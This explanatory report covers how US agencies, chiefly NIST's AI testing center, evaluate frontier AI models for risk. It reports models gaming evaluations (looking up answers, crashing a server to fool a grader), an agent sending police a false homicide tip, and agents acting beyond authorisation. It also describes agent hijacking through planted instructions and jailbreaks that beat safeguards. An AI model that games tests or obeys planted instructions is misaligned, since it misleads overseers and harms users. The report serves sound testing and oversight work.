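# How the US government monitors AI for new and unforeseen risks

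## What does it mean for the US government to monitor AI for new risks?

The United States government monitors advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for new dangers by testing AI models, collecting reports of things that have gone wrong, and working with foreign institutes that do similar work. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department, leads the unclassified testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and it works by voluntary agreement with the companies that build the models. Several other agencies do parts of this monitoring, some of them in secret.

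The "super intelligence" in the center's name is the administration's term for AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, whose full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the U.S. Code's definition of AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. A federal guideline on "SI agents" therefore covers the AI agents that companies run today. Researchers use nearly the same word for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out. Agencies do not have to rewrite older documents, and both sets of terms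 remain in use.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. As the technology improves, last year's frontier model may no longer qualify.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. It has a stated task and set-up, and it produces a score. A typical example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the center and published in October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesize a protein. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale does not release the questions publicly, because models learn the content of widely circulated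 tests and their scores then mean little.

A model's test score depends on the testers as well as the model. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts and computing time. A model with a search tool and ten attempts at a problem may do far better than the same model with one attempt and no tools. Weak elicitation can therefore make a dangerous model look harmless, and nobody can tell this from the score alone.

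Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer adds to stop people from misusing a model. They need separate tests because a model may have dangerous knowledge but refuse to share it. Scale found that models answered most of the questions they had classified as potentially dangerous, and that how readily they answered did not match the balance of risk and benefit.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators authorized. Federal agencies have not yet settled on one definition. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, also counts cyberattacks on AI systems as incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a narrower term, "SI control incident," as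 an event in which one or more AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools) take significant actions that nobody instructed, and in doing so break the limits or human oversight that the operator had imposed. This definition excludes actions that an outsider causes by tricking an agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

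The agencies needed a new term because existing law on cybersecurity incidents covers events in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. But an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may cause a control incident without breaking into anything, and a government that counts only break-ins could miss it.

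### Three kinds of risk

Some risks are known and measured, such as the risk that a model will help someone with chemical weapons. Experts can describe the danger, write questions about it and score the answers, but the measurement is only partial. DualChem set out to measure "uplift", which is how far a model takes a novice beyond what they already know. A question set shows whether the model's answers are right, but not whether a novice who reads them could make anything in a laboratory.

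Other risks are known but poorly measured, and the everyday conduct of AI agents is probably the most pressing of these. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. When an agent was asked to book a flight, for example, earlier methods checked only whether it had booked the right one. The agent could pass after making a huge mistake along the way, such as buying and cancelling two other tickets, and only someone who read through every step would know.

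An unforeseen risk is a danger for which no test exists because nobody has yet described it, so any example has to come from hindsight. A plausible one is a case that the Associated Press mentions, in which an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. One can argue about whether it qualifies, because by October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA listed unauthorized communication with outsiders among the things that agents might do. But sending police a false tip about a homicide is much more specific, and a tester with a list of chemistry and hacking tasks would have had no reason to look for it.

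Risks move between these categories. Once the false tip was reported, it became a known problem without a good test, and with enough work someone could develop a scored test for it. In practice, much of monitoring is moving dangers through these stages before they grow. The center's own mandate mainly covers the last stage, where somebody already knows how to demonstrate the risk. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's national security evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

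### Four ways to learn of a danger

Testing models works best for risks that are known and measured, because someone has to write a test before anyone can run it. Its main advantage is that developers can submit a model for testing before releasing it to the public. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

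Collecting reports works well for risks that are known but poorly measured. No laboratory can reproduce everything that agents do across thousands of businesses, but those businesses see the failures, and enough of their reports would show which ones are common. A report can also be the first sign of an unforeseen danger, if the person who notices something odd thinks it worth reporting. Industry and government distinguish formal incident reporting, in which a company notifies a designated authority of a qualifying event, from the looser exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and officials. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, presents the two side by side. Under the October guidance, as described in the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a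 company first makes any reports the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA. It may then voluntarily tell the center and NSA what the agent did without permission and why. The guidance therefore doesn't require companies to share the information most useful for spotting a new kind of danger.

Investigating after the event is the strongest method for unforeseen risks, because an investigator works backward from the harm and does not need to have guessed the cause. As in Kapoor's flight example, the explanation usually lies in the steps that led to the outcome. Investigators therefore depend on records, and the October guidance asks developers to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its logs and its written reasoning, as far as an inquiry needs them. Investigation comes only after the damage has occurred, which may be tolerable for a mistaken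 payment but not for a biological weapon, so nobody proposes to rely on it alone.

The last method is scanning research and intelligence, which means reading the scientific literature, asking experts, and watching what foreign developers and hostile groups are doing. Scanning can reveal an unforeseen danger before anyone is harmed, which the other methods do only by luck. It is also the vaguest of the four, because it produces hypotheses that somebody still has to test. What it finds also depends heavily on how people frame the search. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the White House commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers in October 2026, covering three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The third area is broad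 enough to include unforeseen risks, while the first two mostly cover places where officials were already looking.

### Who does the work

- The center tests frontier models, American and foreign, and writes voluntary guidance for developers.
- NIST, its parent agency, develops measurement methods and technical standards, including the government's general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents.
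- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, uses a secret benchmark to decide which models fall under the government's voluntary framework for early access, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and receives reports of cyber incidents.
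- The National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department, maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and has the classified knowledge needed to judge a model's answers about such weapons.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law, and can investigate companies.
- The White House Super Intelligence Force, a temporary group under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks and policy; Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its members, among them the FTC's chairman.

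The Justice Department has a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which targets foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### A short timeline

The center is three years old and has had three names. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* gives the dates of the first two.

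- November 2023: President Joe Biden's administration establishes the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs the order on "super intelligence". By 16 October the center is publishing under its present name, CAISSI.
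- 15 October 2026: The Super Intelligence Force adopts its charter, and its 120 days begin.
- 1 December 2026: Democrats are preparing to take control of both houses of Congress in January. House members of both parties have by then formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

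### Measuring a risk and acting on it

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. The center does the equivalent of the crash test, but it cannot set binding standards for developers. The Associated Press also reports that the center has stopped publishing its findings on how AI systems perform.

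The lack of enforcement power is deliberate. In May 2025 Lutnick described a place where people could learn whether someone had checked a model, and added, "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). A company may be more willing to show an unreleased model to an office that cannot punish it, and a tester without enforcement duties can concentrate on measuring accurately. But the company can also decline. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that under Executive Order 14409, which does not require licensing, the government has a gap in its coverage if major developers stay out or the review is too short to identify the risks.

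Other parts of the government do have the power to act. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The center has no authority to give such an order. If its staff find something alarming in a model, the finding has an effect only if the developer chooses to respond or an official with powers the center lacks acts on it.

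## How does the government test a frontier model?

A test of an unreleased model begins with an agreement with the developer, because the center cannot demand access. The developer then supplies the model, and testers choose tasks, run the model on them, score the results and report back to the company. The public may learn some of this or none of it. In one well-documented example, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the center's counterpart, built a simulated attack on a company's computer network and described the test from set-up to scoring.

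### The agreement with the developer

By May 2026 the center had announced agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum let the center receive major new models before and after their public release. The center would also research with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

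Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with the center, by then called CAISI, on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and "targeted research", and allow testing in classified settings. NIST added that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic.

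NIST's stated purpose changed between the two announcements. It wrote mainly about the science of AI safety in 2024, and about national security, voluntary product improvements and the state of international competition in AI in 2026. The core of the arrangement was still early access in exchange for expert feedback.

Much remains up to the developer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the original memoranda as not legally binding. In either year, NIST announced no minimum testing period and no requirement that developers fix the problems testers find or hold a release until testing ends. A company that hands over a model a week before launch would seem to satisfy the arrangement as NIST described it, though a week may be too short for the longest tests.

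### Getting the right version of the model

NIST says that developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. Testing without safeguards matters because someone who later finds a way around a model's refusals would get whatever knowledge the refusals had blocked. If the model doesn't refuse, testers can measure its ability first and examine the public version's safeguards separately.

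The drawback is that nobody outside will ever use the version being tested. Developers also keep training their models, so a result for one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) may not hold for the next. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested one checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then received a newer one under the same name that did better on AISI's hacking tests.

### What the security agencies add

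A civilian tester can ask a model how to design a nuclear weapon but cannot check the answer, because the correct answer is classified. Writing a good question is also a problem, because a precise enough one reveals which details matter.

The center's way around this is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

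- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They lend the center specialists and technical facilities, develop new tests with it, and join in red teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail or misbehave. The work covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as the center's usual subjects of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

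The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started such work with Anthropic before the taskforce existed. It began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, which Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Sharing the lessons outside that environment was harder, because NNSA staff could not freely tell the company what they had found, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations.

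According to Anthropic, after a year of red teaming, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The company then generated several hundred artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%.

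These figures don't establish that false alarms would be rare in real use. They imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 2% or 3% could still raise no false alarms on about a hundred harmless prompts, and at that rate false alarms would far outnumber real cases in use. Anthropic did see false alarms once the classifier was running. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together recognized them as harmless.

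Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, objects to the whole exercise. According to the institute's summary of her view, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier protects nothing. This is a serious objection to the classifier but seems a weaker one to the testing, because a tester with a security clearance can check, as a company cannot, whether a model can piece together something dangerous from public material. Anthropic did not report what the red teaming found about Claude's actual knowledge, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

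### Choosing the tasks

Hacking is easier to test in the open. The usual test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". Software can check the answer instantly. But each challenge tests only one skill, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines.

UK AISI therefore built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a virtual network for practice attacks. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. The attacker's goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, the model scouts the network, exploits weaknesses, steals passwords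 and other credentials, moves from machine to machine and takes software apart to see how it works. The steps fall into nine milestones, so a model that stops partway still gets a partial score.

The model works as an agent in a loop. It reasons about the situation, decides what to do next, issues a command and reads the output. It has Kali Linux, a widely used collection of hacking tools. When a run becomes too long for the model's memory, the set-up condenses the earlier part so the model can continue.

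UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains why the range is an easy target. The range has no defenders on duty and lacks defensive tools that real networks often have. The model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. A model that finishes the range can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside, but the institute says it cannot tell whether the same model would succeed against a well-defended one.

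The center's advice on choosing and running tests is in NIST AI 800-2, a draft it opened for comment in January 2026. The draft covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software can run and score without a human judge. Its three parts cover choosing what to measure and which benchmark to use, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, such tests cannot meet every objective and are most useful when time, expertise or money is short.

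Tests of agents need additional rules because the results depend on the software around the model and on what testers let it access. The international network of government AI institutes, now abbreviated NAAIMES, left both agent tests and red teaming out of the practice document it published in July 2026. For agents, NAAIMES (2026) refers readers to the center's draft and to work by outside researchers. Some of those researchers think the draft needs more on agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers the center findings on how reliably agents perform.

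NIST has two other documents on related problems. AI 800-4, a report from March 2026, covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems once they are in use. AI 200-2, a draft from August, gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### How the computing budget changes the score

The simplest way to improve elicitation is to give a model a larger budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. This lets an agent work longer, try more approaches and recover from mistakes.

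*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the UK ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of leveling off. According to the paper, using the larger budget takes no special technical skill. An attacker with enough money could therefore do the same.

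UK AISI found a simple pattern in its cyber tests: each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula,

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(budget),

where b is the gain per doubling. Take an invented model that succeeds 30% of the time with 10 million tokens and gains 6 points per doubling. It reaches 36% at 20 million, 42% at 40 million and about 50% at 100 million. Another 20 points would require a billion tokens. A tester could honestly report either 30% or 50% for this model, and a reader who didn't know the budget would have no idea how to compare the two.

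Testing a model with a small token budget can miss an ability entirely. About 8% of the tasks in UK AISI's set of shorter hacking challenges required a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some required 50 million. A tester who stopped earlier would have concluded that the model couldn't do them. The problem is worst for the longest tasks. The Decoder reports that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. But a larger budget doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. Larger budgets help mostly when an agent can check its own work, as when it runs an attack and sees whether it succeeded.

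A small token budget is still useful for comparing models from different years. For this reason, UK AISI caps every model at 2.5 million tokens per task in its long-running series on hacking ability. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap understates what current models can do. That is acceptable for measuring a trend, but a test of how dangerous a model is should allow as many tokens as a determined attacker would use. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, the most that testers allowed, so even that score doesn't show the most it can do.

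### What ten attempts can show

The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The newer checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts, but ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the model improved.

A model's success rate in ten attempts is an estimate of its true rate, the share of successes over a very large number of attempts. The exact 95% interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in that estimate. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 7% to about 65%. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, the model would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, the model would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about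 26% to 88%, so the two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%.

Overlapping intervals don't quite settle whether one version is better, so testers can also compare the two directly. Together they succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts. If both were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). That is too weak a result to establish an improvement, but it doesn't rule one out. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, testers would need more than 40 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At 100 million tokens an attempt, that is more than 4 billion tokens for each version.

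Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint was better. It completed the institute's second range, an attack on industrial control systems called "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. The average number of steps completed can also be more informative than the number of finished runs, which treats a failure at step 31 the same as a failure at step 2.

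For a government worried about misuse, the exact success rate may matter less than it seems, because a single finished run proves that the model can do the task and an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true rate were 7%, the bottom of the first interval, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. At 30%, they would do so 97% of the time. This assumes that nobody notices the earlier attempts, which is true on the range but often wouldn't be at a real company.

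### From one set of questions to a broader claim

Question sets have a similar problem. The score describes performance on those particular questions, but the reader usually wants to know about the whole subject. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models, a February 2026 summary of AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger pool of similar questions the set could have come from.

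Generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy need different error margins. For generalized accuracy, a valid standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. The best result on DualChem, the set of 600 chemistry questions, was about 67%. If the model answered each question once and each answer was scored right or wrong, the standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 71%. The margin for benchmark accuracy is smaller because the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer them the same way again. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark is therefore not always good evidence that they differ on the subject.

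The center and its NIST colleagues also recommend a technique that AI testers seldom use, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form it treats each answer as a contest between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The method estimates both quantities from all the answers at once. Applied to 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks, it gave narrower error margins than simple averaging, at the price of extra assumptions about the questions.

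It also showed differences that an average score hides. A group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to get the same logic question right on one try and wrong on the next. This could matter for a dangerous subject, because someone who asks an inconsistent model the same question five times may eventually get the right answer, though they would still have to recognize it.

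### Models that cheat

Testers can also misread a score if the model didn't solve the task they had in mind. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched records of the center's past tests for such cases. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what it should measure and how testers built it, so that the score no longer measures the intended skill.

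Some agents found existing answers to the test problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used their tools to look up solutions posted online. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to repair old bugs in real software, o3 looked up the later, corrected code. The center had given agents internet access in that test so they could install the software they needed. The center had also once accidentally left a puzzle's answer in a configuration file, where agents found it.

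Other agents fooled the automatic marking. In the center's private version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a specific known flaw in a server, but for some tasks the marking software checks only whether the server has stopped responding. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes how GPT-4o got credit by flooding the server with random data until it went down, which took none of the skill the task was meant to test.

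Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. It accounted for 0.3% of Cybench runs and about the same share on SWE-bench Verified, counting both looked-up code and fixes that merely satisfied the tests. On CVE-Bench it reached 4.8%. If a model scored 30% on a test with that much cheating, about a sixth of its apparent successes would be false. Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model the center checked tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag, and none guessed correctly.

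These figures are lower bounds, because the center had far too many transcripts for people to read and used other AI models to find the cases. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that three reviewer models receive each transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with an "other" category for anything new. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the center counted cases with an average rating of 5 or more. People then confirmed the successful cases that the models had flagged, but nobody systematically read the unflagged transcripts.

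Hamin and Edelman advise testers to review transcripts, close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the task and agree on which tools agents may use in each benchmark. Cutting off internet access, for example, prevents an agent from looking up the answer, but it also makes the test less like the conditions in which a real attacker would work.

### Reporting back, and what the public sees

After testing, the government gives the results to the developer. In the 2024 agreements it promised to suggest safety improvements, and NIST now uses the phrase "voluntary product improvements". Specialists from other agencies give their feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The nuclear classifier is one example of a product change that resulted from testing, and it took more than a year. NIST has not announced any procedure for checking whether developers act on the feedback.

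The public sees much less. NIST's list of the center's publications includes joint pre-release tests with UK AISI from the center's first years and assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 after its release in June. NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but gave only that total. An outsider can't judge how much a reassuring result means without knowing the token budget, the number of attempts and the rules on tools.

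Confidentiality is a real obstacle to testing, though it can also be an excuse. A developer may not want to reveal an unreleased model, and a tester may want to keep its questions private, as Scale does with DualChem. In March 2026 the center signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing across organizations without pooling their data. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says that the two organizations will look for ways to run rigorous tests even when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay secret. NIST did not announce a finished test with the agreement.

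Another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched a more public program in July 2026, called the AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organizations contribute datasets that nobody else has, NIST keeps them sealed, and developers volunteer their models for testing on them. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026), so the program doesn't yet cover the weapons and hacking risks that the center tests for. According to the road map published with the program (NIST, 2026), it started with results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tests and post scores, with their margins of error, on a public leaderboard.

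## What have the center's tests found?

In its published tests, the center found ways to manipulate or misuse most of the systems it attacked, and it found Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Its clearest practical success was finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. But the public record is small, and it is lopsided because every model that has been the subject of a full report since the end of 2024 is Chinese.

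### Two American models in late 2024

The center was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) when it published its first tests of unreleased models, which it ran jointly with UK AISI. The first model they tested was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks afterward in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

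The new Claude was no better than the others at hacking. It solved 13 of 40 public challenges, while the best comparison model solved 14. It was better than the others at improving machine-learning models, averaging 57% on a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the most that people had achieved). The best of the others averaged 48%.

On multiple-choice questions about biological research, the model scored about the same as the comparison models and mostly well below human experts. When US AISI gave it bioinformatics tools, it sometimes beat the experts, which shows how much results can depend on what testers do to draw out a model's abilities. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

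Publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. They called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

The second model was OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench. o1 solved 18 of them (45%) at least once, and the best comparison models solved 14 (35%). The standard error on each score was about 8 percentage points, so the scores alone don't establish that o1 was better. The puzzle-by-puzzle results are slightly stronger evidence, because o1 solved every puzzle that any other model solved. But its lead over the best of them was only four puzzles. If two equally good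 models differed on four puzzles, the same model would solve all four about one time in eight.

UK AISI's part of the o1 report gives two different success rates for o1 on tasks that require the skills of a cybersecurity apprentice. The summary gives 46%, level with the best comparison model, but the detailed results give 36%, which would put o1 behind. Neither figure is alarming, but the ranking in the summary may be wrong.

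The institutes cautioned that their scores may understate o1's ability, because they tested an early version that had trouble using tools and they spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They also warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether o1 was safe to release.

The two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that autumn. According to NIST, this was a pilot to learn how to test models together, and it used benchmarks that were probably already too easy to produce new findings.

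### Hijacking AI agents

An AI agent reads emails, files and web pages as it works, and it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions someone else has planted in that material. In agent hijacking, an attacker uses this weakness to make the agent do something harmful.

The center published experiments on hijacking in January 2025, again using the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the center used AgentDojo, a free set of tests from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office and a bank. In each scenario, an agent doing an ordinary job comes across data containing a malicious instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out.

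The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The center and UK AISI then designed new attacks for this model, developing them on some office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. A tester using only the existing attacks would have concluded that the model was fairly safe.

Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the center tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had a 57% chance each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The smaller rise implies that the chances varied widely and that about a fifth of the attacks hardly ever worked. The average also combines tasks that differ in harm, such as sending an innocuous email and running a malicious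 program.

About a year later, the center helped analyze a much larger public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, some models were much more resistant than others, and more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was not true. The center's account did not rank the models by name, so a company choosing an agent could not use it to tell which were more resistant.

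The center released its improvements to AgentDojo for anyone to use. A Federal Register notice on agent security (2026) later cited the center's hijacking research as having demonstrated the risk.

### Flaws in American products

In July 2025 the center, by then CAISI, applied what it had learned about hijacking to a real product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and websites for its user. Early access helped the center understand how the agent worked before it tested the released version.

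According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center found two previously unknown security flaws. Its staff first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

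This is probably the best evidence that the center's work makes people safer. The testers found specific flaws that the developer had apparently missed, and the developer fixed them quickly. The flaws were in a combination of ordinary software and an AI model, so testing the model alone would not have revealed them. However, the center was testing the released product, so users were apparently already exposed.

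The center and UK AISI also attacked the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which use classifiers to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found several ways around them before and after release, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and, in one case, redesigned the safeguards because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic doesn't say which weaknesses the center found and which UK AISI found.

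Both accounts come from the companies. The center's own notice, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), is three paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. A company has much less reason to describe flaws it didn't fix than flaws it did.

### Chinese models, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

The center's most detailed reports since 2025 are about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The first covered three models from the company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. The center tested them against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

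NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, gives the main results. The best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

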